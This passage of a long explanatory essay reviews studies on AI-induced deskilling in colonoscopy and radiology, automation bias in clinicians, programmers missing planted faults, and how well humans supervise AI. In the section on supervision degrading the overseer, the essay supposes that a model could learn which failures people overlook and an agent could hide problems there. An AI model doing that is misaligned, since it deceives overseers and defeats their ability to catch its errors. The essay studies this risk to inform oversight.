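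The flight management computer is a better comparison for generative AI than the autopilot is, because it does work that pilots used to do in their heads. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher whom Lenharo interviewed, calls generative AI the first technology to automate various faculties of thinking and interpretation. That seems a little too strong, since navigating a plane takes both thinking and interpretation. But a flight management computer only handles flights, while a language model can do tasks as different as diagnosing a patient and writing a legal argument.

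Casner's pilots had learned to fly and navigate without automation before they relied on it, whereas a student can use a language model from the first lesson. The experiment is therefore evidence about losing skills already learned (deskilling), not about failing to learn them in the first place (never-skilling).

The AI that doctors use in colonoscopy does much less than either. As the doctor moves the camera through the bowel, the software draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth. The doctor still steers the camera, decides whether the growth is real and removes it.

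### Nineteen doctors in Poland

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel lining that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared two groups of colonoscopies done without AI, one from the three months before the introduction and one from the three months after. It left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each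 done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

Before AI was introduced, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, on days when they worked without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall could plausibly be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The fall was remarkably fast for a loss of skill. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it, so they can hardly have forgotten how to spot a growth through lack of practice. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would resemble the fractions experiment in which people who had just lost their assistant skipped more problems. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that fit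 this account. In one, doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when a colonoscopy AI was on. In the other, doctors who read mammograms detected less when they expected a computer to help them.

### Other explanations for the fall

Poland's national screening programme also stopped during the study, on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that a heavier workload could explain the drop. But the study's figures exclude the screening colonoscopies that doctors did before the programme stopped, so their total workload may have grown much less.

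The change in patients may matter more than the workload. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60 barely changed the result. However, the researchers could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the centres had not recorded why 37% of patients came.

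The results from days with AI are a reason to suspect that the patients differed. On those days the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had managed before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such systems raised detection by about 8 points. With similar patients and equally careful doctors, one would therefore expect about 36%. The system may have helped little in these centres, or the doctors may have searched less carefully even with it on. Or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, which would lower both rates without any loss of skill. (The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% is small enough to be due to chance.)

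Budzyń and colleagues interpret these figures differently. If regular use of AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that compare doctors' performance with and without AI will exaggerate how much AI helps, because the doctors' unaided performance will have declined.

A few doctors also account for much of the fall. The detection rate for the five women among the 19 fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The five women account for about two thirds of the overall fall. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. More likely, some doctors had an unusually good three months before the system arrived and then returned to their normal level. The researchers mention this explanation themselves, and they found the same pattern among centres, where the one with the highest starting rate (39.7%)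 fell by 12 points. Still, detection fell in all four centres and for most of the doctors, which the researchers describe in The Hospitalist as a sign of "a genuine change in behavior".

Doctors inspect the bowel mostly while they slowly pull the camera back out. The study had no record of how long this took, which would have shown whether they had begun to hurry.

Margondai and colleagues relay another objection, that the study's other measures did not decline significantly, which would be surprising if doctors had really lost skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare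 that the true number could have fallen or risen by almost half.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but suggest that doctors had moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as inspecting blind spots. They think this is safe only if hospitals make sure doctors keep the skills they need when the AI is off or wrong. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, and call for better trials to test whether the effect is real.

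### Norway and Japan

A later Norwegian trial measured what doctors could do once the AI was gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, including adenomas.)

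| Share of colonoscopies with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors, who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, did no better with the AI and no worse after it was removed. Three of them did better afterwards than before, and three did worse. Their true rate after AI could be from about 23% to 31%. A fall proportional to the Polish one would have lowered their rate to about 22%, just outside that range, so the trial is fairly good evidence against a lasting loss of that size.

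The Polish finding could still be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors no longer have the AI, which would make sense if the effect was a lapse of attention. The Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the software less, since it didn't help the experienced ones. The Norwegian trial also ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would not have detected a similar loss if the Polish doctors mostly missed small adenomas, as their steady rate of advanced ones suggests.

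Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese hospital where half the examination rooms had AI. This was closer to the Polish situation because doctors worked both with and without AI, but it lasted three years. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the hospital had AI continued to improve, and those who had found few stayed about the same. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and the study had no group that never used AI.

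Finding more adenomas may also not be the best sign of skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the rooms without AI, including more than twice as many cancers. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But an invasive cancer is usually hard to miss, so a difference this large might also mean that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI, even though the researchers had matched the two groups on known characteristics. Either way, the comparison is about how doctors work with the AI on, so it doesn't show that they lost any skill.

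### Have trainees failed to learn?

Medical educators worry more about people who start out with AI, but have less evidence about them. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their detection rate was 36.3% afterwards, compared with 31.9% at the start, but this is weak evidence of learning because the gain was practically zero after adjustment for differences between the phases. The patients had changed, for example, and two of the seven doctors did more than half of the group's colonoscopies in the last phase.

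The lack of any gain could mean that AI held participants back. The last phase came on average 17 months after the first, and people early in their careers might be expected to improve in that time. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after the first 300 colonoscopies, so the participants may have had little left to learn. The trial had no comparison group without AI, so we can't tell from it whether they would have improved without AI.

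In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov say the eye-tracking experiment suggests that doctors with AI wait for its boxes instead of searching the bowel systematically. An experienced doctor already has a way of searching to go back to, but a trainee who learns with the boxes might never develop one. This is a plausible way for the harm to come about, but nobody has yet tested it over the length of a doctor's training.

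Other trials have tested AI as a teacher. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes an experiment in which 12 radiology residents learned to assess ultrasound images. Those who trained with AI scored 52, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, 45 first-year residents studied for an hour a day. One group used textbooks and websites, another used ChatGPT, and a third used ChatGPT and had a weekly tutorial in which a doctor corrected ChatGPT's answers. The third group did best, but no group had the tutorial without ChatGPT, so the doctor's teaching may explain most of the difference.

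Both results are encouraging for AI that teaches, much like the results for AI tutors in schools. But they don't show what happens to a trainee who spends several years doing ordinary work with software that finds the growths for her.

Surveys about deskilling are easier to find than measurements of it. In a 2026 survey for the medical publisher Wolters Kluwer, 77% of doctors, 70% of nurses and 68% of patients said they were concerned about deskilling, according to the publisher's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*. The survey covered 355 clinicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026).

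Survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but 'deskilling' is a top concern* reports that 88% of doctors in another survey felt at least mild apprehension about losing skills, and 70% were somewhat or very concerned about today's students and residents. But in a survey described by Diagnostic Imaging, only 39% of respondents were concerned about over-reliance and loss of skills. Doctors who train residents may well have noticed something that researchers haven't measured yet, but none of these surveys tested anyone's skill.

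### Perception, manual control and diagnosis

The pilots' perception held up well: they noticed the faults in 47 of 48 cases, even with the warnings turned off. Perception is also the skill that the Polish doctors may have lost, at least for a time, but the two tasks are quite different. Pilots look at the altimeter constantly, and a wrong reading soon conflicts with other readings. A small adenoma can look much like the tissue around it, and if the doctor doesn't see it, nothing else will reveal it. Noticing it takes steady attention, which may weaken when a machine helps with the search.

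Pilots kept their manual control skills, apart from some loss of precision. One would expect the same of colonoscopy doctors, since the AI never moves the camera for them. The Polish doctors failed to reach the far end of the large bowel in 4 of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 8 of 648 afterwards, too few failures to tell whether anything changed.

Diagnosis was among the pilots' weakest skills, along with keeping track of the route. It is also the skill closest to working out why an AI's code fails or its legal argument doesn't hold. The colonoscopy studies counted the growths doctors found and didn't test how well they reasoned about them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI and found only the Polish study. It is still unknown whether doctors who let a language model suggest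 their diagnoses get worse at diagnosing by themselves.

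## How much must people understand to supervise an AI?

Pilots and doctors can lose some skill and still be good enough to supervise a machine, so a loss of understanding matters only if it makes people supervise worse. In experiments where researchers plant errors, people who know less usually catch fewer of them. But experienced doctors also follow wrong advice, and programmers who could have found a fault often don't look for it. People can easily catch some mistakes even in work they couldn't do themselves.

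### An empty line on a tax return

Suppose an AI prepares a small firm's tax return and leaves out the deduction for a van the firm bought that year. A bookkeeper who knows about the deduction notices the blank line where a large figure should be, but a colleague who doesn't know about it sees only a return whose sums add up. People most need to know what to expect when the error is an omission. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, likewise finds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

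Taking over from the AI requires being able to do the work. If the tax office rejects the return, the colleague knows something is wrong. He can ask the AI to try again, but if the second version is wrong too, he has to work out the deduction himself or find someone who can.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested how well people catch errors in a subject they are still learning. Their 177 participants studied introductory statistics with a chatbot programmed to make some factual errors. They had an online textbook and a search engine, and could earn a small bonus for reporting problems. According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems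 right, compared with 60 to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none. Some may have noticed an error without reporting it, but such low scores suggest that most believed what they read.

Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work for someone who knows little. Participants with less prior knowledge also lost more on the practice problems. However, Stevens Institute of Technology lists only people with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers as having reported fewer errors. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people who know less are harmed more than that they catch fewer errors.

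### Missed errors and wrong advice

Automation bias takes two forms. People miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or they follow the machine's advice when it is wrong. Researchers can measure both by choosing cases they know the AI gets wrong and giving them to people.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

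| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well, so a hospital that saw only those cases could not have told who would supervise the AI best. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time.

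The researchers didn't test anyone without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so part of the gap between the two columns may come from good suggestions raising scores rather than bad ones lowering them. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in the same 20 brain scans twice, once with a real AI system and once without. In half of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless. Without AI, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings that these spots were not aneurysms, but with AI they were certain in only 7. The three very experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings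 either way.

Experience protected these specialists completely but Dratsch's only partly. The groups are too small to show that experts are immune, and false alarms may be easier to resist than other errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study by Yan Chen and colleagues in which ten readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. When the AI marked something harmless, readers were more likely to recognise a healthy patient than without AI.

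One explanation is that a reader can examine and reject a false alarm, but has no reason to check any particular place when nothing is flagged. If so, the kind of mistake an AI makes matters a great deal. A lawyer can look up a court case that a language model invented, but to notice that it left out a relevant case, she has to know or suspect that such a case exists.

### Physicians with a language model

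A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects people. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

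The physicians offered flawed recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. The loss may have been larger among physicians who read the recommendations, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

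The comparison group had correct recommendations, so some of the gap reflects help that the other physicians didn't get. The trial also didn't include physicians who hadn't taken the course, and they might have done even worse. Still, 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT were clearly not enough.

### Experts make both mistakes

Experienced people also miss errors in routine work. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply written by AI, and planted errors in four of the drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

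People sometimes know enough to catch an AI's error but trust the AI more than themselves. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, doctors training in breast imaging classified scans and recommended what to do next. In 19% of the cases where the AI's risk estimate was wrong and the doctor classified the scan correctly, the doctor still changed the recommendation to follow the AI.

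Experts can also make the opposite mistake and ignore correct AI advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to do this, especially if the advice contradicted their first diagnosis. Novices were more easily misled by wrong advice.

The share of errors a supervisor catches means little without knowing how often they reject good work, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Shaoshan Liu (2026) reanalysed several experiments and found this trade-off in one on judging art, where people who held up better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

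In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants would have done better by always following the AI, which was right in 75% of trials. They overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and right advice in 20.8%. Even if every override of wrong advice led to the right answer, they would have been right in only 64% of trials. Adding a human check to an AI's decisions can make the decisions worse if the person can't tell good output from bad.

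### Checks that don't check much

Early on, researchers studying supervision mostly asked whether people could spot an error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, also asked when people check for one. They interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said their checking depended on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their trust in the AI. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Another checked the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

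Checking everything would take away much of the benefit of using AI, so these people weren't simply careless. But several realised they had checked too little only after something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

The researchers then gave 36 people short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't detect. For example, a program that had to add up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

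Programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which there were results (39%). Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. This is the most direct evidence here that people who know more about the work supervise it better. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill. Programmers who often delegated work to AI agents caught no more faults than those who rarely did.

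In 65 of the 71 cases, people checked something beyond the supplied tests. But many reran an example they already had, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Testing a charge together with an equal refund exposes the fault, because the total should be zero and isn't. People produced evidence like this in 35 cases. In five of them they didn't realise what it meant, and in four others they recognised the fault but failed to fix it. The remaining 26 cases account for all but two of the 28 repairs.

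Participants couldn't tell how well they had done. In 79% of the cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost twice as long on tasks where they caught the fault, though part of that time must have been spent repairing it.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent fault came right after a task in which the tests had failed, people fixed it half the time. When a trouble-free task came in between, they fixed only one fault in 11. That last figure comes from six people, so it is suggestive at best.

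### When checking is easier than doing

The strongest objection to requiring much understanding from supervisors is that people can often check work they couldn't have done. Someone who can't solve an equation can substitute the AI's answer and see whether the two sides match, and someone who can't cook can tell when soup is too salty.

Checking is easy in these cases because people can compare the answer with something they already have. A patient who gets a letter about her appointment knows what the doctor said. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These reviewers did far better than Biro's physicians, and one likely reason is that a reviewer can compare such a note with what was said.

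An AI's synthesis of several articles is harder to check. To see whether it has left out an important disagreement, the reader has to go back to the articles and do much of the work the AI was supposed to save her. She can quickly check whether a figure in the summary appears in the source, but this doesn't show whether it was the right figure to include.

How an AI presents its work also matters. In a later experiment, reported in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that people caught more of a chatbot's errors of logic when it was less wordy.

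Even an easy check requires someone to think of it. In the billing task, adding up one charge and one refund takes no programming skill, but a person has to suspect that the program might handle refunds wrongly. That takes some conceptual understanding, though less than writing the program does. A supervisor needs to know how a refund should change a bill, but may not need to remember how to write a loop.

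### Tests and proofs that a machine can check

Software can take over some of the checking completely. Developers run automated tests on a program in seconds, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a mathematical proof. A mathematician who trusts the checker doesn't have to follow an AI's proof to know it is valid.

A person who relies on a machine-checked proof still has to know what has been proved. Suppose a developer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, along with a machine-checked proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The developer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Mathematicians face the same problem when they translate a theorem into the checker's language, since a small error in a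 definition can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one.

The statement is usually much shorter than the proof or program, so the supervisor has less to read and can concentrate on what she wants. Two sentences are enough to specify sorting. But specifying a hospital's billing software includes deciding what should happen when a patient cancels a treatment that the insurer has already partly paid for, and that requires understanding how the hospital bills its patients.

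Tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the cases someone thought of. A participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment ran the tests and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". No machine can check whether a summary is fair or a legal strategy wise, because nobody can state exactly what makes a summary fair or a strategy wise.

### Managers who can't do the job

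Hospital directors supervise surgeons without being able to operate. Most large organisations would be impossible to run if supervisors had to understand the work they supervise.

A hospital director can supervise a surgeon without relying on her own knowledge of surgery. She can see how many of his patients recover, ask another surgeon for an opinion and check his licence. The surgeon also has a career to lose and can tell her when a case is beyond him. Some of this carries over to AI. A manager who can't read code can count how often the AI's programs crash and hire an expert to inspect a sample.

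This approach works best when results arrive soon and are easy to interpret. If a firm learns only after ten years that a patent is worthless, it has already filed hundreds of others. A track record is also less informative when the company replaces the model every few months, because the new one may fail at different things. And the approach relies on having an expert to ask, so managers can get by with knowing less only if enough other people understand the work.

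Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, argue that directing AI is becoming its own kind of expertise, which they call orchestration. The orchestrator judges and answers for work she may not be able to do herself, so she needs to tell excellent work from passable work and sense when something is going wrong. They worry that AI may take over the entry-level jobs where people have traditionally developed this judgment. They support the argument with cases rather than measurements, and people might learn to judge AI's work by directing it. However, frequent users of agents in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught no more faults than others, which is a small piece of evidence against that possibility.

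A good manager also has to recognise when she can't judge something, so she can ask for help. AI may make this harder. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to leave a question unanswered, although the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have abandoned correct answers they would have given without it.

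### Letting another AI review

If people miss so many errors, a second AI could look for them instead. It doesn't get bored and can read every line. AI companies already do this on a large scale, as in Anthropic's automated monitoring of its agents.

How much a second AI helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose an AI makes 60 errors and a reviewing AI catches 80% of them, leaving 12. If a person then catches half of those, six remain. But the 12 are probably the most plausible errors, so the person may catch far fewer than half. Two models trained on similar text may also make the same mistake, in which case the second will approve the first one's error.

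*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a form of AI review in a randomized trial with 72 physicians. As in the earlier trial, physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, its color based on the average rating from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, though the true gain could be anywhere from 1 to 14 points.

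This is encouraging, and using models from different families is a sensible way to reduce shared mistakes. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The physicians also still had to decide what to do when the light was red. A warning can help them find a wrong diagnosis, but they need to know medicine to correct it.

AI review is most useful where errors are common and a reviewer can recognise them from the work itself. It is less useful when the instructions were wrong, because the reviewing model may check the work against the same mistaken instructions that the first model followed. If AI reviewers settle the easy cases, the human supervisor sees mostly cases on which models disagree, and she gets less of the practice with ordinary work that would prepare her to judge them.

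### Does supervising an AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an AI agent has to pursue her goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than she can read them, and repeatedly stops for her permission to continue. After enough harmless requests, she approves them without much thought. Her skills also fade, as Bainbridge warned.

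Developers often train AI systems on people's approval, a step that Bainbridge's plants did not have. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed plans, training will favour such plans, which are harder to examine critically. This weakens supervision further without anyone intending it, and makes the next round of approvals a worse guide for training. A model might also learn which failures people tend to overlook, and an agent could then hide a problem where nobody is likely to look.

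Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that people using a search engine evaluate documents, while people supervising an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a plan they must keep in mind. They doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because tired people don't read explanations closely and wrong explanations can mislead them. They also doubt that better-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary, partly because people's approval is a poor measure of whether an AI behaved well.

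Each link in this argument is plausible, and studies of automation bias support some of them, but the whole loop remains a hypothesis. Part of the evidence comes from users' own accounts and from the brain recordings in Kosmyna and colleagues' small essay study. The trial with patent lawyers is evidence against the loop, because three months of working with AI made experienced lawyers better at finding faults in a draft by themselves. However, they were drafting patents with an assistant, not approving an agent's actions all day.

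### What a lower catch rate costs

If people do get worse at supervising, the damage depends on how much work the AI does and how good it is:

Undetected errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − share caught)

In a made-up example, an AI produces 1,000 pieces of work, and 60 of them (6%) contain an error. A supervisor who catches 67% of the errors lets about 20 through. If she catches only 50%, she lets 30 through, about 1.5 times as many.

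| | Outputs | Error rate | Share caught | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 6% | 67% | 20 |
| The supervisor catches fewer | 1,000 | 6% | 50% | 30 |
| The AI also improves | 1,000 | 4% | 50% | 20 |
| The AI also does eight times as much | 8,000 | 4% | 50% | 160 |

The AI has to make a third fewer errors to offset the fall in the share that supervisors catch. Improvements of that size are common from one model to the next, so better AI could easily make up for somewhat weaker supervisors. More output is a bigger problem. If the AI does eight times as much work, its error rate would have to fall to 0.5% to bring the number of undetected errors back to 20, even if the supervisor could check all that work as carefully as before.

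The same loss of skill also does more damage where supervision is good. If a supervisor's catch rate falls from 95% to 90%, twice as many errors get through. A fall from 20% to 10% is twice as large in percentage points, but only an eighth more errors get through. Organisations that rely on their checkers to catch nearly every error are therefore the most vulnerable to a loss of skill.

The formula treats all errors as equally serious and leaves out good work that the supervisor rejects. It also treats the error rate and the catch rate as independent. But a better AI may make fewer but more plausible mistakes, and people who see few mistakes tend to stop looking for them. The supervisor would then catch a smaller share of the mistakes, which would cancel part of the gain from a better AI.

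Quiz scores can't replace catch rates in the formula, even when the numbers are similar. Shen and Tamkin's developers averaged about 65% without AI and 50% with it, close to the catch rates in the example, with the widest gap on debugging questions. But in a debugging question, developers see a few lines and know that something is wrong with them, while a supervisor has to decide whether to look at all. The catch rate also depends on the error. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed the silent fault 75% of the time in the billing task and 8% of the time in another.

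## What helps people keep their understanding while using AI?

Researchers have tested changes to AI tools more thoroughly than any other remedy. An assistant that asks questions, or gives full answers only on explicit request, seems to prevent much of the loss of understanding that occurs when people use AI just to get answers, but it doesn't reliably leave them better off than ordinary practice. Regular work without AI probably helps too, though most of the evidence comes from studies of memory and of pilots. The strictest proposal would bar an AI company from releasing a system if the staff responsible couldn't explain their own work, but no one has tested it.

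### Questions in place of answers

A tutor that only gives hints leaves students to work through each step themselves, so they get the practice they would lose by copying answers. The Turkish students' tutor worked this way, and it prevented the harm caused by the ordinary chatbot but produced no gain.

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested a more active tutor on 400 American adults who couldn't yet turn a word problem about a fence into an equation. Everyone had to attempt each of three practice problems before getting any help. In one, a rectangular yard with sides x and y had 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate that needed none, and a participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The AI tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and then how the gate changes the amount of fencing, until the participant reached 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Other participants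 just saw the correct equation, with or without an explanation.

The tutor led people to the right answer after 64% of their errors. On a test right afterwards, they scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than people who had read explanations, but only on harder versions of the problems they had practised. A gap this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The tutor made no detectable difference on two questions that went beyond the practised skills. Practising with the tutor took 13 minutes instead of 7, and the people who read explanations could have done two or three more problems in the extra time, so the experiment can't show that questions from a tutor are better than more practice.

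An explanation that AI wrote for the participant's own mistake helped no more than a standard one. Neither reliably helped more than seeing the correct equation, although people rated the explanations as more helpful.

Hints did worse than answers in a study of 50 people by Alexandre Clin Deffarges, Nataliya Kosmyna and Pattie Maes, summarised in MIT Media Lab's *Comparing Interaction Strategies for AI systems in a Learning Context*. Participants watched a video about nuclear safety protocols and then studied with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that gave only hints, or a program that adjusted its difficulty to their brain signals. On an immediate test, the ordinary chatbot group had gained over 0.8 SD more than either of the other groups. Most of them had just asked for answers. People who got hints tried to reason at first but gradually gave up.

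The researchers tested people immediately, so they don't think the ordinary chatbot produced deeper learning. The subject may also matter. The questions were mainly about facts, and hints can help a person work out an equation but not a safety rule that nobody has told her.

### Study modes and tutors that wait

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) lists three commercial study modes that emphasise guiding questions: ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode. The gains in Sierra Leone are some evidence that this kind of product helps, but teachers there had made Gemini's tutoring mode part of the lesson. A student at home can turn a study mode off or open a different chatbot.

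Students may also ignore a tutor that waits for them to ask. Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year randomized trial, summarised by Asher and colleagues, of Kh​anmigo, the AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools. Students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Their standardized test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as other students gained from Khan Academy's exercises without generative AI. A meta-analysis of human tutoring found an effect of 0.32 standard deviations. Asher's tutor stepped in after every mistake, which may matter as much as withholding the answer.

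How an AI teaches also seems to depend on which company trained it. *StudentBench* (2026), which found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on the GRE (an admissions test for graduate schools), checked whether tutors used practices such as asking students to explain or letting them try first. Models from the same company scored similarly on these practices, and the ranges for different companies' models didn't overlap.

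### Making the finished answer harder to get

A designer can also leave the answer available but first ask for something such as an attempt or an explanation. The best evidence is for explanations. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites research on Cognitive Tutors, teaching software that predates language models. Students who had to explain their steps understood the concepts better, and did better on new kinds of problems, than students with otherwise similar tutoring. Responding to these requests takes time, and some students will type anything to get to the next screen.

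In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), even a small obstacle to requesting help made people ask a simulated assistant less often. Those who asked for help did worse once the assistant was gone, though this may be because weaker solvers asked more often.

Maier and colleagues had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then solve six without help. During practice, some had an AI assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only if they explicitly asked for it, which fewer than 40% did. The group with the assistant got 62% of the test right, compared with 65% for people without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Liu and colleagues' similar experiment, most people with AI had mainly asked for answers, and AI users did more clearly worse on the test. However, Maier's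 participants also saw the correct solution after every problem, so having to ask for the full answer may not be the only reason their scores differed so little.

### Showing people what they hand over

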